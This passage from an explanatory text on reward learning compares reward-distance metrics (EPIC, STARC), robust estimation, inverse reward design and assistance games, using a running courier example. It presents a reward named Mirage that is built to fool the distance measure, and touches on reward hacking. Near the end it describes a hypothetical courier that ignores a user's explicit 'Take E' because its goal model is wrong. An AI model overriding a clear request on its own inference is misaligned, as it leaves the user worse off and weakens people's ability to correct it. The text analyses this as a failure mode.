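| AIRL, unrestricted | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances clearly separated the good from the bad. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random and expert runs almost never visit that spot, so the distance computed from them is small, even though a policy trained on Mirage goes straight there. Only the mixture covered the spot often enough to expose the problem.

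In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the choice of data for measuring distance also changed which reward looked closer to the truth. On the training runs, a reward fitted to noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one fitted to perfect comparisons (0.165). On the behaviour of the trained policies, it was farther away (0.164, against 0.130). *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the averages in EPIC's first step include transitions the reward model never saw in training, where its output may be meaningless.

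### A tighter distance, for one environment

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC treats some equivalent rewards as different. For example, a bonus for finding the swing bridge open and an equal penalty for finding it closed cancel out if the bridge is open half the time, but they change the EPIC distance. The researchers' Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics remove this difference as well as shaping. One version replaces the reward for each action with

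$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ now follows the real dynamics and $V^\pi$ is the long-run value of each state under any fixed policy, such as a random one. The method then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the gap between them, as Skalse and Abate did in their work on misspecification.

Skalse and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the true return lost by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the current one. The loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance between the true and inferred rewards. For any two rewards, some such switch loses at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward values, which can be huge even when all policies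 earn nearly the same return.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly.

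The extra precision also makes the result specific to one set of dynamics, so the designer has to compute the distance again if the dynamics change. EPIC is therefore the more natural choice when nobody knows which environment the reward will be used in, and STARC when the designer can sample the new environment.

Neither distance can certify a reward for a real user, because nobody has the user's true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods or datasets and trusting the largest group that agrees. This would help with random errors, but not with a bias that all the datasets share.

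### Putting a number on the remaining doubt

If the evidence leaves several rewards possible, a designer can still find out how much the ambiguity matters for a particular decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer whose worst-case error across all those rewards is smallest, and reporting that error with the answer.

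The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return across all feasible rewards and takes their midpoint, so its error is at most half the distance between them. Suppose the courier has seen only choices between A and B, and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The advantage of D over E is 0.6 − 1.5$a$, so it ranges from −0.9 to 0.6. Rob-ReL would estimate −0.15, with an error of at most 0.75, while the true advantage is 0.3.

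In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person called Alice values three objects on a road, and the learner has six demonstrations and comparisons from her. The feasible differences between two policies ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64. The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and it is weak here because the range doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers. The guarantee is useful in practice as a warning to collect more evidence before acting.

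### Treating a written reward as evidence

Doubt is also appropriate when someone has written the reward down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer chooses a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind. If the designer writes $\tilde r$, the probability of this choice under a true reward $r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(J_r(\tilde\pi)/T\big)$$

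where $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in the design environment, and $J_r$ is its true return. This is the noisily rational model again, with written rewards as the options.

Suppose a designer in a town without flower beds gives the courier a reward of −0.2 per minute. This choice is equally consistent with every value of $b$, because $b$ has no effect in that town. The courier should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about minutes but not about flowers. In the paper's main example, a robot navigates with a reward written for maps without lava and learns to treat the value of lava as unknown.

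When a reward is uncertain, the choice of action depends on how the planner handles the uncertainty. If $b$ could be −0.5, 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average is 0, so a courier that maximises expected reward takes E, through the flowers. A courier that plans for the worst case takes D, which is worth −2.4, because E could be worth as little as −2.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this cautious kind of planning, and their robot goes around the lava.

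A drawback of caution is that a machine may avoid everything new, including a harmless zebra crossing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst reward among those that correlate with a stated one, and raises the same concern. It therefore considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This excludes bizarre possibilities, but it also excludes anything that matters and has no feature, such as a dog on route B.

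### Assistance games

A machine can act while it is still inferring the goal. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues developed this approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces assistance games back to earlier work by Fern and colleagues. To get the most reward, the machine may act, watch or ask. The person also has a reason to teach, for instance by choosing a route that makes their preferences clear even if it isn't quite the best one.

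Suppose the courier is 86% sure that its user is careful. Taking E loses 0.26 on average, and taking D loses 0.38. If asking "D or E?" loses 0.1 and gets a considered, correct answer, the courier should ask. Once it is more than about 96% sure, taking D loses less than 0.1 on average, so it should stop asking. The courier can decide when to ask by comparing these losses, without a separately programmed rule.

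Solving such games is hard because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero* tackles this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they have. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to search ahead, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. In a test with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. This shows that the approach can save people work in a large but well-defined task, but not what happens when someone wants something outside the set of possible goals.

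### When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

Uncertainty makes a machine cautious only about the possibilities it considers. For the user with $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.3, the courier wrongly puts the probability of "careful" at 96%. The user then says "Take E". In the courier's model, a careful user would choose E over D 43% of the time, so the request looks like an ordinary slip and the probability of "careful" falls only to 91%. The courier still rates D higher at any probability above 90%, so it ignores the request and takes D, which leaves the user 0.9 worse off.

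A machine with a single fixed reward is worse off than one that considers several goals, because it has no reason to ask anything, but that doesn't help this user. A larger set of goals would help, and *AssistanceZero* shows that the set can be enormous. However, even a set of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings may not account for a wish to leave the neighbour's view clear.

Another approach is to reserve some probability for an unlisted goal, as GOOD does. That would detect that this user has one, but it can't reveal a concern that has never affected the person's choices. If the user hates cobblestones and none of the old routes had any, the record won't show it.

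The most direct protection is a rule that doesn't depend on the inference, such as always obeying a clear request to stop or change route. With that rule, the courier takes E. A careful user who says "E" by mistake loses 0.3, a third of what the rule saves the other user. But the rule works only if someone notices the problem in time to object, so it is least useful when the courier delivers unsupervised.
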